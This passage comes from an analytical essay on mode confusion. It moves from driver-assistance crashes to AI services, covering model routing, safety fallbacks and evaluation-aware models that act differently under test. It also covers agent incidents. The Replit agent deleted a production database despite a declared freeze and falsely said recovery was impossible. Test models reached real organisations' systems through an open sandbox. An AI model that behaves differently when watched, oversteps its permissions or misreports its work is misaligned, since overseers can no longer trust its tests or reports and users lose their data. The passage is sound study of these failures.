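Drivers can also believe that the automation is on when it is off. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes a possible case. In May 2025, a Ford F-150 sped up on an exit ramp near Toledo, Ohio, hit a guardrail and rolled over. The driver's wife, a Ford engineer who was in the passenger seat, told Ford that he had tried to turn BlueCruise off but it would not disengage. The driver told a court that the cruise control had malfunctioned. Ford answered that its data showed both systems off for the last 20 seconds and the gas pedal pressed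 all the way down.

Ford benefits from this account, and the driver may have been right. If Ford's data are correct, he probably pressed the wrong pedal, and his belief that the cruise control was still on may have kept him from realizing it. He may also have formed that belief only afterward, to explain why the truck sped up.

### What drivers expect the systems to do

Ford knew about misunderstandings of this kind before it launched BlueCruise. In 2018 it had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, GM's hands-free system, on a Michigan highway. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reviewed, one in four drivers wrongly believed that Super Cruise would bring the car back if the automatic steering failed and the car left its lane. Four in five missed the first warning to take the wheel, a flashing green light, though they noticed later ones.

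Ford tested its own system in California the following year. More than half of the drivers did not press the correct cruise control button, and 60 percent expected the car to return to its lane by itself. When Ford simulated an event that required the driver to take over, 10 percent did not respond to the first prompts.

These were mostly first encounters with an unfamiliar system. Ford says that people learned quickly, that almost everyone in later pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive, and that it has seen no sign of confusion among customers since. GM objects that the 2018 results do not reflect its current system. Both responses are reasonable, but a driver who understands the critical features after one drive may still not know about an exception that the drive did not include, such as the 65 mph limit.

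Frequent mistakes by the car can teach drivers where its limits are. When AAA, the American motoring association, tested several cars in heavy traffic, it recorded a notable event every 3.2 miles, or about every nine minutes (*2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems*, 2025). Drivers had to intervene in 85 percent of these events. The most common was a poor response to another vehicle cutting in. Such events often remind commuters in heavy traffic to keep watching, but on an empty highway the same car may go for an hour without a visible mistake.

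Adding modes creates other errors. Researchers had 16 people drive a car with manual, Level 2 and Level 3 modes on a public highway, while a person secretly stood in for the automation. Some participants switched off Level 2 without meaning to, and some were confused about which mode they were in after leaving Level 3. The experiment was too small to show how often such errors occur, but Novakazi et al. (2025) cite several earlier studies in which drivers of cars with more than one level of automation were very unsure which mode was active.

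Some drivers form expectations of a system from its name before they use it. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers. According to FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* (2019), a trade press account, the survey covered five Level 2 systems: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. All five required the driver to keep watching the road.

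Drivers were considerably more likely to think it safe to read a book, text or talk on a cellphone with "Autopilot" than with the other names. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* reports that 6 percent thought it would be acceptable to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the others. Both shares are small, and people who say this in a survey may not do it. But the names affected people's expectations, and a driver who thinks a Level 2 system permits a nap has mistaken it for a much higher level of automation.

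In a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, two-thirds thought advertising overstated what driver-assistance systems could do, and 30 percent named misunderstanding or misuse of the systems as the leading cause of safety problems. The Business Times reported these opinions in *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety*. Brembo, a brake manufacturer, paid for the survey.

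### A crash in San Antonio

On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the center lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was traveling at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered before the impact. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, though its driver was heavily intoxicated.

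The Ford's driver knew which mode he was in. He told the police that BlueCruise had been engaged, and the recorded data confirm it. In a ten-minute recording from the same trip, which ended five and a half minutes before the crash, the car switched from hands-free to hands-required mode twice and displayed an alert each time. The driver put pressure on the steering wheel within two seconds of both alerts.

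However, he was not watching the road. The highway was straight and lit, and an attentive driver could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds at that speed. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford warned its driver to look at the road 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he mostly looked at the center screen, which was giving him directions to a charging station, and his final glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The NTSB's report gives his total time looking ahead in those five seconds as about one second in its analysis and no more than 0.4 seconds in another passage.

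During those five seconds, the car's driver monitoring system classified him as attentive. It gave a warning only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away about 96 percent of the time without triggering a warning. Euro NCAP, Europe's new-car safety program, uses a stricter test that also counts repeated short glances away and requires two seconds of looking ahead to restart the count.

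Short glances at the road leave little time to react. The NTSB cites a simulator study by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens in which hazards appeared about 2.5 seconds before a possible collision, just as drivers looked up from a display inside the car. Drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and had no crashes. All the drivers were steering manually, with no automation.

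The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted and relied too much on the automation. It judged that he understood BlueCruise's functions and limitations, because he had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown knowledge of the system when he talked to Ford. It did not list mode confusion as a cause.

There is strong evidence that the driver was not paying attention and that he knew which mode was active, but much weaker evidence of what he thought that mode would do. Mileage is a poor guide to this, as experience was for pilots, and the manual would not have told him about the 65 mph limit. He declined an NTSB interview. He may have believed that the car would brake for a stopped vehicle, which would be mode confusion and would help explain why he felt free to study the map. Or he may have known that it might not, and taken a chance because the road was nearly empty.

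Drivers' beliefs, like pilots', are hard to infer from their behavior. In its simulator experiment, *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* treats good driving after the automation suspends itself in fog or where lane markings have disappeared as a sign of accurate mode awareness. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* questions inferences like this, since a driver can know exactly which mode is active and still look at a phone.

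The San Antonio driver had about 12 seconds to see the Honda, so paying attention would probably have been enough to prevent the crash, whatever he believed. He already knew which mode the car was in, so a mode warning would have given him no new information. Better monitoring of his gaze might have helped, and the NTSB recommended that Ford make its system detect accumulated short distractions. But eye tracking does not detect false beliefs, so a driver who watches the road while wrongly thinking the car is steering would pass the check until the car began to drift.

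### Updates that change what drivers know

A manufacturer can wirelessly update a car's software and change how its modes behave after the owner has learned them. An update can also be used to reduce confusion. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use and observed a trend of avoidable crashes involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its models equipped with any version of Autopilot. The remedy was a software update. According to NHTSA, Tesla meant it to make the driver warnings more effective and "to reduce mode confusion". NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

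But an update can make an owner's knowledge out of date. Suppose a car's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles above 65 mph, and the manufacturer lowered that threshold to 55. An owner who had learned from experience that the car slows for stopped traffic at 60 would now be wrong, and might not find out until the car failed to slow. A message on the screen could explain the change, but the owner would have to read it, understand it and remember it at the right moment. Other people who drive the car might never see it.

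Improvements also carry a risk. If an update halves the number of poor responses to vehicles cutting in, the driver intervenes less often but gets fewer reminders that the system has limits, and the remaining failures come with less warning.

Little research seems to measure what drivers know before and after an update, so these arguments rest on how people learn other systems. The closest evidence from aviation is Sarter and Woods's survey, in which 737-300 pilots had trouble with three versions of the same software. Updates do not explain the San Antonio crash, because the Ford was still running its factory-installed software, which was the latest version available at the time.

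## What counts as a mode in general-purpose AI

A car has few enough modes for an owner's manual to list, even if the manual leaves out a threshold such as 65 mph. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text and code in response to almost anything a person types, and nobody has a complete list of the ways their behavior can change. Taken literally, the definition of a mode as any setting or state that determines how a system responds is too broad to be useful for these models. A model computes each reply from all the text it receives, including the earlier conversation, so every message would put it in a new mode.

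The definition works on an airliner because autopilot modes have other properties that nobody needed to spell out. A mode lasts for a while, it has a name, and it changes the aircraft's response in the same way each time. Some states of an AI system have all of these properties and others have few or none. They fall into three layers:

- Settings that the user chooses.
- States that the provider or its software sets, which the user may not see.
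- Differences in behavior that the model learned in training, with no declared state behind them.

### Settings the user chooses

A user can typically choose which model answers, how much it reasons before replying, and whether it remembers earlier conversations. Many coding tools also have a planning mode, which proposes changes, and an acting mode, which makes them. These are modes in the full sense, and they allow ordinary mode errors. Someone who types "delete the old versions" to see what the tool would propose will lose the files if the tool is in acting mode, much as a user of Norman's experimental editor lost a manuscript by typing "edit" in the wrong mode.

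Users can know which setting is on without knowing what it does. Claude Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending business, at "high" effort, though many people would expect the highest level, "max", to give the best results. The first edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, gave the best level as "max", and its changelog records the correction to "high" two days later. This is one result on one test, and the gap may have been small. But users have much less data than Anthropic for learning what an effort setting does.

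Memory is harder to keep track of because it adds text that the user did not type in the current conversation. Two people can send the same question to the same model at the same effort level and get different answers because of something one of them wrote weeks ago. The user can see that memory is on, but may not be able to see which stored note affected the reply.

With five models, four effort levels, memory on or off, and planning or acting, these settings would have only 80 combinations, and a company could describe them all in a manual.

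### Routers, updates and misrouted requests

The second layer includes the choices that software makes for the user. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used an automatic router to choose which model answered each question. The router failed on launch day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had been out of service "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). He promised to make it clearer which model was answering, adjust how the router made its decisions, and make it easier to select the slower "thinking" version by hand.

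Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports the router fault alongside wider disappointment with the release. A user who got weak answers labeled GPT-5 could reasonably conclude that the model was weak, when part of the problem was the router. The MD-88 captain made a similar mistake when he blamed altitude capture for not arming. Altman did not say how many people the fault affected, and some complaints were surely about the model itself.

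The Decoder (2025), an AI news site, reported that ChatGPT would also automatically switch users who reached a message limit to smaller "mini" versions of GPT-5 until the limit reset. This resembles altitude capture, since a known threshold triggers the change. A user who knows the limit and keeps count can predict the switch, which was not possible with the router.

An update can change a model's behavior while its name stays the same. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28. Willison noted that OpenAI had already made five major updates to the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o since its launch.

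Strictly speaking, an update replaces the system instead of switching its mode. But to a person who sees only the name "GPT-4o", the version works like a mode with no indicator. A change toward sycophancy is also unusually hard to notice. A pilot can see that an aircraft has failed to descend, but a person who is told that their plan is sensible may feel reassured. The users most affected may therefore have had the fewest automation surprises.

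Sometimes the provider does not know about the state either. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on August 5, 2025, when some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went by mistake to servers set up for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The fault affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

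The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. The fault was a mode in a fairly strict sense because it lasted from one message to the next and changed how the system responded. It had no name or display, since nobody had intended it. Two users could type the same thing and have consistently different experiences, and Anthropic describes the reports it received as confusing and contradictory. Anthropic's tests did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The engineers did not at first connect the jump in complaints on August 29 with the load change, and they deployed a fix on September 4.

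Another of the three faults shows where the concept of a mode stops being useful. A bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. This depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The hidden conditions that triggered the bug changed so quickly that knowing them at one moment would not have helped a user predict the next reply.

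Providers also deliberately change a model's behavior through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Most people never read these instructions, though behavior they attribute to the model partly depends on them. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models, and largely corrected this by changing the system prompt on its own website. A developer who used the same model without that prompt would not have gotten the correction.

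Long conversations create a similar problem. Once a conversation outgrows the context window, the software has to drop or summarize the earlier parts. Suppose a user writes at the start that a report must not name any clients, and the summary leaves this out. The user can still scroll up and see the instruction, but the model no longer receives it. This makes the screen more misleading than the display in Degani's car, which showed nothing false about the cruise control.

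### What providers disclose about fallback

The best documented of these provider-set states in 2026 is fallback, in which a less capable model takes over when a safety filter flags a request. The filters are classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories. Two help pages, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, set out which model takes over for which subject:

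| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Sensitive biology | Building frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |

A person who moves from Opus 5 to the newer Opus 5.5 and asks a question about virology may therefore still get an answer from Opus 5. The difference can matter a lot. According to the system card, Fable 5 scores about the same as Mythos 5 where its classifiers do not trigger, and about the same as Opus 4.8 where they do.

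Anthropic displays this change reasonably well. The user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the response showing which model wrote it. The model menu then stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If the user does, the same filter may trigger again, because the original request is still in the conversation. A user who does not understand this could switch back several times without success, like the pilots in the simulator who suggested pressing the approach button again to get out of approach mode.

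The trigger is less obvious than the display because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and web search results. Text that the user never typed can therefore cause a fallback. This is an indirect mode change, which the author of a web page could set off without knowing it.

If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation. For developers who connect their own programs to Claude, switching is off unless they set it up. Until they do, a flagged request returns the status code that normally means success, along with a stop reason. A program that checks only the status code would treat the refusal as a completed answer.

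According to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its model-testing software, Anthropic publishes a machine-readable list of the fallback models permitted for each model. The documentation gives only Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Fable 5, whereas Anthropic's help page also lists Opus 5. The two sources may describe different ways of accessing the model, or one may be older. Someone who relied on just one of them could be wrong about which model would take over.

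An earlier safeguard for requests about building AI models was much less visible than the current one. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model would give weaker help with such requests and that this would be "not visible to the user". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the methods from the original text, which included altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, and adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

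*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the next day that researchers and developers had objected strongly. A person could get a deliberately weakened answer and have no way of knowing it. Anthropic apologized, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and changed the safeguard to a visible fallback. The original design was meant to avoid helping the developers most willing to break Anthropic's terms, since a notice tells them when to rephrase. But it would have caused mode confusion on purpose, because the people affected would have been wrong about what the system was doing. The more carefully it hid the weakening, the less chance they would have had of finding out.

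### Learned behavior with no declared state

In the third layer, a model's behavior changes with the text of the conversation, not through a switch, server or filter. Its answers can change when the user rewords a question without changing its meaning. They can also drift over a long conversation, because each reply becomes part of the model's input for the next one, so an early mistake or change of tone can carry forward. Companies have tested long conversations less thoroughly than short exchanges. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post from December 2026, lists longer interactions among the areas where the company is still extending its tests.

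Researchers have better measurements of evaluation awareness, in which a model's output or internal activity indicates that it is in a test. The term does not settle whether a model is aware of anything. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models and found that it could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. Its AUROC score was above 0.7 at the best layer of each model, meaning that, given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, it would rate the test prompt as more test-like over 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The difference in activity is real but moderate, and the result does not show that the models' answers depended on it.

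The most informative study of behavior comes from OpenAI. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined six models doing long tasks in which they came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. It compared how often the models responded properly in a safety test with how often they did so in similar real cases, drawn from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, though one might expect a model to behave better there. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's news report on the research, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

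Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and Hsu and Arnesen used this text to look for an explanation. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones. What they wrote about the purpose of the test mattered more:

| What the model took the test to be measuring | Share of attempts that succeeded |
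|---|---|
| Whether it respects warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Whether it resists malicious instructions planted in its material (the opposite) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

These results make sense, because ignoring a warning is the right response if an attacker planted it. The same response is correct in one test and wrong in the other, just as entering "33" on the Air Inter A320 was correct in one descent mode and wrong in the other.

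The table alone shows only a correlation, since harder cases might have produced both more wrong guesses and more failures. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also varied what they told the models. Telling the models that a test was under way made no significant difference to the success rate. Telling them the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted it substantially, in opposite directions. This also measures sensitivity to wording, although the added words gave the models information rather than just rephrasing the task.

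Hsu and Arnesen matched the test and real cases only approximately, and all six models came from one company. OpenAI adds that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them, even though its scores did not accurately predict how often they would succeed.

Other studies disagree about how much recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behavior changes little when they write that they are in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Hsu and Arnesen's result may explain part of the disagreement.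 If behavior depends on what a model presumes a test is for, studies that record only whether the model recognized the test will get different results depending on the purposes their tests suggest.

Anthropic measures this differently. In audits of its models, an investigator with tools for reading internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that signs of test awareness are connected to a concrete choice the model made. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether the awareness made behavior better or worse, or by how much.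 This criticism is fair. As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out, a model can behave well because it is in a test, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The percentages also describe audit transcripts, not ordinary use.

Test awareness appears to be increasing in other companies' models too. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. By thezvi's reading in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's latest model also shows much more of it than its predecessor, though the evidence about its effect is mixed. OpenAI expects the trend to continue because more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent or artificial details in a test.

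The people who test the models are the most likely to be misled by this. They observe a system under one set of conditions and have to predict its behavior under another, with no reliable sign of whether the two are equivalent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

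### Does AI make mode confusion wider?

Mode confusion could be more widespread in AI systems than in aircraft and cars if AI systems' states are harder to list, the same input does not reliably get the same response, and more people can change the state. The evidence differs for each condition.

Companies can list many of the states, such as the settings they offer, the models a router can choose and the permitted fallbacks, and could publish that list even where they do not. The conditions for moving between those states are much harder to write down. An A320 reverts to open descent at a fixed margin above the flap limit, which a pilot can memorize, but a classifier has no such number for a user to learn. Anthropic calls Fable 5's filters intentionally broad and keeps adjusting them to reduce false alarms. It is also working on factoring in how far it trusts an account, so two people might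 send the same request and get answers from different models.

Nobody can list the states of the third layer. If a model's vocabulary contains 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰ possible messages that are ten fragments long, far more than the tens of millions of states that the programs Rushby used could routinely search. The formal method for finding mode confusion also needs a complete specification of the system, and none exists for this layer. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot put a model in every possible environment and must rely on tests and observations in more limited settings.

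The same input also does not always produce the same response. Anthropic explains that Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks one at random, usually from the likeliest words that together make up 99 or 99.9 percent of the probability. An autopilot's response is a function of its input and its state. For a model, the state determines only a probability distribution:

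P(response | input, state)

An operator can therefore be right about the state and still be surprised by an unlikely response. A pilot who understands "VNAV ALT" can identify the mode by reading it once, but inferring a model's state from its behavior is harder. Suppose an observer can see only whether a model respected a warning, and thinks the model is equally likely to have interpreted the test as one of warnings or one of planted instructions. At the success rates in OpenAI's study, the model would fail 38.7 percent of the time in the first case and 77.2 percent in the second. One failure would make the second case only about twice as likely as the first, and it would take five independent failures in a row for the odds to pass 20 to 1.

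Random choice is only part of the explanation, and people may exaggerate its importance. Users can often set a model to pick the most probable word every time, although Anthropic found in December 2024 that one of its systems occasionally dropped that word even then. Random choice also matters less in some tasks than in others. For example, a model that assigns all the probability to one answer to a sum will give that answer every time.

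AI services differ most clearly from airliners in who or what can change the system's state. On an airliner, the crew, the aircraft's own logic or a fault can change the mode, and new software normally arrives between flights. In an AI service, the user can change a setting, but the provider can also replace the model overnight, a router can send the next message to a different model, and a stranger's web page can trigger a filter. Providers do not all change models for the same reasons. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load, while OpenAI switched users to a smaller model when they reached their message limits. Both policies are defensible, but a user who moved from one service to the other could easily carry over the wrong expectation. The Nagoya investigators thought the captain might have done the same with expectations from the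 747.

This supports the claim that AI creates more opportunities for mode confusion, but it does not measure how often confusion occurs. Sarter and Woods asked pilots what they believed and tested them in a simulator. The companies reported how many requests were affected, but we cannot tell what a user believed from the fact that a request went to the wrong server. Mode confusion requires a false belief, and many users probably have no belief about the router at all.

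There may also be less confusion than the number of states suggests. Someone using a chatbot can usually read the reply before acting on it, whereas an aircraft in the wrong mode keeps flying. Anthropic's fallback notice is in plain language and is much clearer than the two abbreviations on the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver. Being able to read the reply first helps less when a bad answer looks like a good one, as the sycophantic replies did, and when the system acts before anyone has read what it wrote.

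### Whether "mode" explains anything in the third layer

A sceptic can accept this account of routers and fallback but still object to the third layer. They would argue that drift, odd behavior in tests and sensitivity to wording are ordinary unpredictability, and that calling them modes makes them sound better understood than they are. "VNAV ALT" is a useful label because a pilot who understands it can predict what the aircraft will do. Nobody can predict a chatbot's behavior that way from being told it is in "long conversation mode". People also answer differently depending on how a question is phrased, and become careless after hours of talking, but nobody says they have changed modes.

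The history of the concept is a reason not to call every change in a model's behavior a mode change. Later writers narrowed Norman's broad category of mode errors, and this usage would broaden it again. It could also lead designers to the wrong remedy, because they usually respond to mode confusion by improving the display, and a model may have no definite mode to display. A label such as "test mode" could even mislead testers into thinking they had found the cause of the change.

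The explanation can also become circular if the only evidence that a model was in a different mode is that it behaved differently. The term is useful only if someone can identify the mode in some other way and knowing it improves predictions of what the system will do. The sticky misrouting meets both conditions, since Anthropic could check its records to see which server had handled a request, and requests sent to the wrong server got worse answers. Drift does not meet them at present, because "the conversation has drifted" is usually just a description of the answers.

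Behavior under test is an intermediate case, and it is the best argument against dismissing the idea of modes in general-purpose AI altogether. Hsu and Arnesen used a model's reasoning text to identify what it presumed a test was for, separately from whether it went on to succeed. When they set that presumed purpose themselves, the success rate moved in the direction they would expect, which is more than ordinary unpredictability. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes further evidence from Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. Because they had trained the difference in, this shows that a model can have such a state, but not that commercial models generally do.

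The same findings show how easily researchers could name the wrong mode. Telling the models that they were being tested changed very little, so the obvious label, "being tested", would have been wrong. A more specific state predicted their behavior, and it could differ for every test. Researchers cannot always read that state, because models do not always write down what their internal activity indicates, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.

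The sceptic is therefore mostly right about wording and drift, at least until someone finds a state that predicts them. Someone who relies on a model for something important would learn more about both by sending the same request several times, in different words and in a fresh conversation, than from any indicator a provider could display. Users do need an indicator for a router or a fallback, however.

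## Misreading what an AI agent is doing and what it may do

An AI agent is a system built on a general-purpose AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It may delete a file or send an email before anyone reads what it wrote. Its user therefore supervises it, much as a pilot supervises a flight management system (FMS), but usually without comparable training.

### One instruction, thirty steps

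Woods and Sarter's three conditions for automation surprises all apply to AI agents: the system acts without a new command, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and its feedback is weak.

Agents can act for a long time on one instruction. *When Should Users Check* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports that long agent tasks often take 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes. The researchers tried nine agent systems and found that most ran a task from start to finish without asking the user to confirm anything. Some paused, but only when they could not continue, for example because they lacked a password. An FMS also carries out a long sequence after one instruction, but it follows a path the crew can inspect beforehand. An agent chooses each step based on the last one, so even a user who has approved a plan cannot know the exact sequence in advance.

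Users' mental models of AI agents are weak partly because people give agents instructions in ordinary language. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that research on supervisory control dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, while agents' users are mostly untrained people delegating open-ended tasks. In one incident they collected, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs near him, expecting a list of options. The agent instead bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card.

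AI agents give users plenty of feedback, but it is hard to use. Zhou and colleagues found that some agents listed each step with a screenshot, some showed an activity log, and some offered only a playback of the screen. All of these show far more than an airliner's mode annunciation. But a user has to go through a long record to find the one step that matters, and a click that deletes something can look much like a click that opens a menu.

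### Done, permitted, real

A user can be wrong about what the agent has done, what it is permitted to do, or whether it is working on a test copy or the real system.

Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to tidy a computer desktop. The user could not see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. This user was wrong about what the agent had already done. Such a mistake can lead to the wrong next instruction, but it is not mode confusion, because it concerns the agent's past actions rather than its current setting.

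Permissions are closer to modes because they last and determine what a command can do. A Cursor coding agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, where developers test changes. It used an access token, a credential that lets software act on an account. Somebody had issued the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with the backups stored with it.

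Whether an agent is working on a test copy or the real system is the closest of these distinctions to a classic mode. A command that clears a database is routine cleanup on a test copy but a disaster on the live system. Permissions and environments both meet the criteria that drift in a long conversation did not, because someone can check them independently of the agent's behavior, and knowing them helps predict what a command will do.

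### The code freeze at SaaStr

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze". Fortune (2025) describes the freeze as a measure to prevent changes to production systems.

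The freeze was an instruction typed to the agent, and no software enforced it. SaaStr writes that Replit's design at the time made it impossible to enforce a true freeze. A user who relied on the freeze had what Degani and Heymann call an augmenting state in his mental model, because he expected the system to enter a mode it did not have. Fortune's description contains the same mistake, as do the agent's messages, in which it called the freeze a protection designed to prevent this kind of damage.

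| Subject | What Lemkin expected | What happened | What the agent reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code freeze | No changes without his permission | The agent ran commands that deleted the data | That it had violated his instructions |
| Database | Separate databases for trying out the app and for live data | One database served both purposes | That it had destroyed all production data |
| Recovery | He seems to have believed the agent at first | A rollback restored the data | That recovery was impossible |

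It is unclear how firmly Lemkin believed the freeze would hold. He gave the instruction eleven times in capital letters, which suggests he had seen it fail. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that by the day before he discovered the deletion, he had learned to work around the agent's "rogue changes". He believed more firmly that the preview and live versions of the app had separate databases. SaaStr writes that it never occurred to the team that they shared one. That false belief made the agent's other errors much more dangerous, because a user who thinks an agent is working on a copy has less reason to stop it.

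Lemkin accepted the agent's statement that it had destroyed every version of the database, then tried the rollback anyway and found that it worked. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his posts about this. After he went back to work, he wrote on July 20 that nobody could enforce a freeze in apps like Replit. Seconds later, by his account, the agent broke the freeze again, so his accurate understanding of the freeze did not prevent the violation.

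The Stack, a technology news site, notes that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also doubts that a quickly built project should be called "production", and points out that Replit's documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. A user who had read the documentation would have known that the agent was wrong, though few people would read it just after losing their data.

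Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically. Its agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, so a user who mistakes live data for test data can no longer cause a deletion that way, even if they never notice the mistake. The copy can lag slightly, so an agent might wrongly report that a new record is missing, a much less serious error than deleting data.

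Masad also promised a mode for planning without changing code, and Replit later released a read-only plan mode, according to Tessl, which sells AI coding tools. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Plan mode stops the agent from editing while it is on, but a freeze also has to hold when somebody switches back to building.

### Evaluations with a way out to the internet

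Lemkin was one user of a commercial product. In 2026, specialists at Anthropic made a similar mistake about the systems they were using to test their own models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the company's account.

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with exercises in which a model must find secret information on a fictional network. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environments. In six test runs, models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

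Neither company knew that the connection was open. The first incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of the three until late July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's staff were therefore wrong about the state of their environment for about three months without experiencing an automation surprise. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents either.

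Six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed is about one in 23,500. Most runs gave staff no reason to question the setup, because a model that solves the exercise inside the fictional network behaves the same whether or not it can reach the internet. The crew of Korean Air Lines 007 had a similar problem.

The models' reasoning text shows what they took the environment to be:

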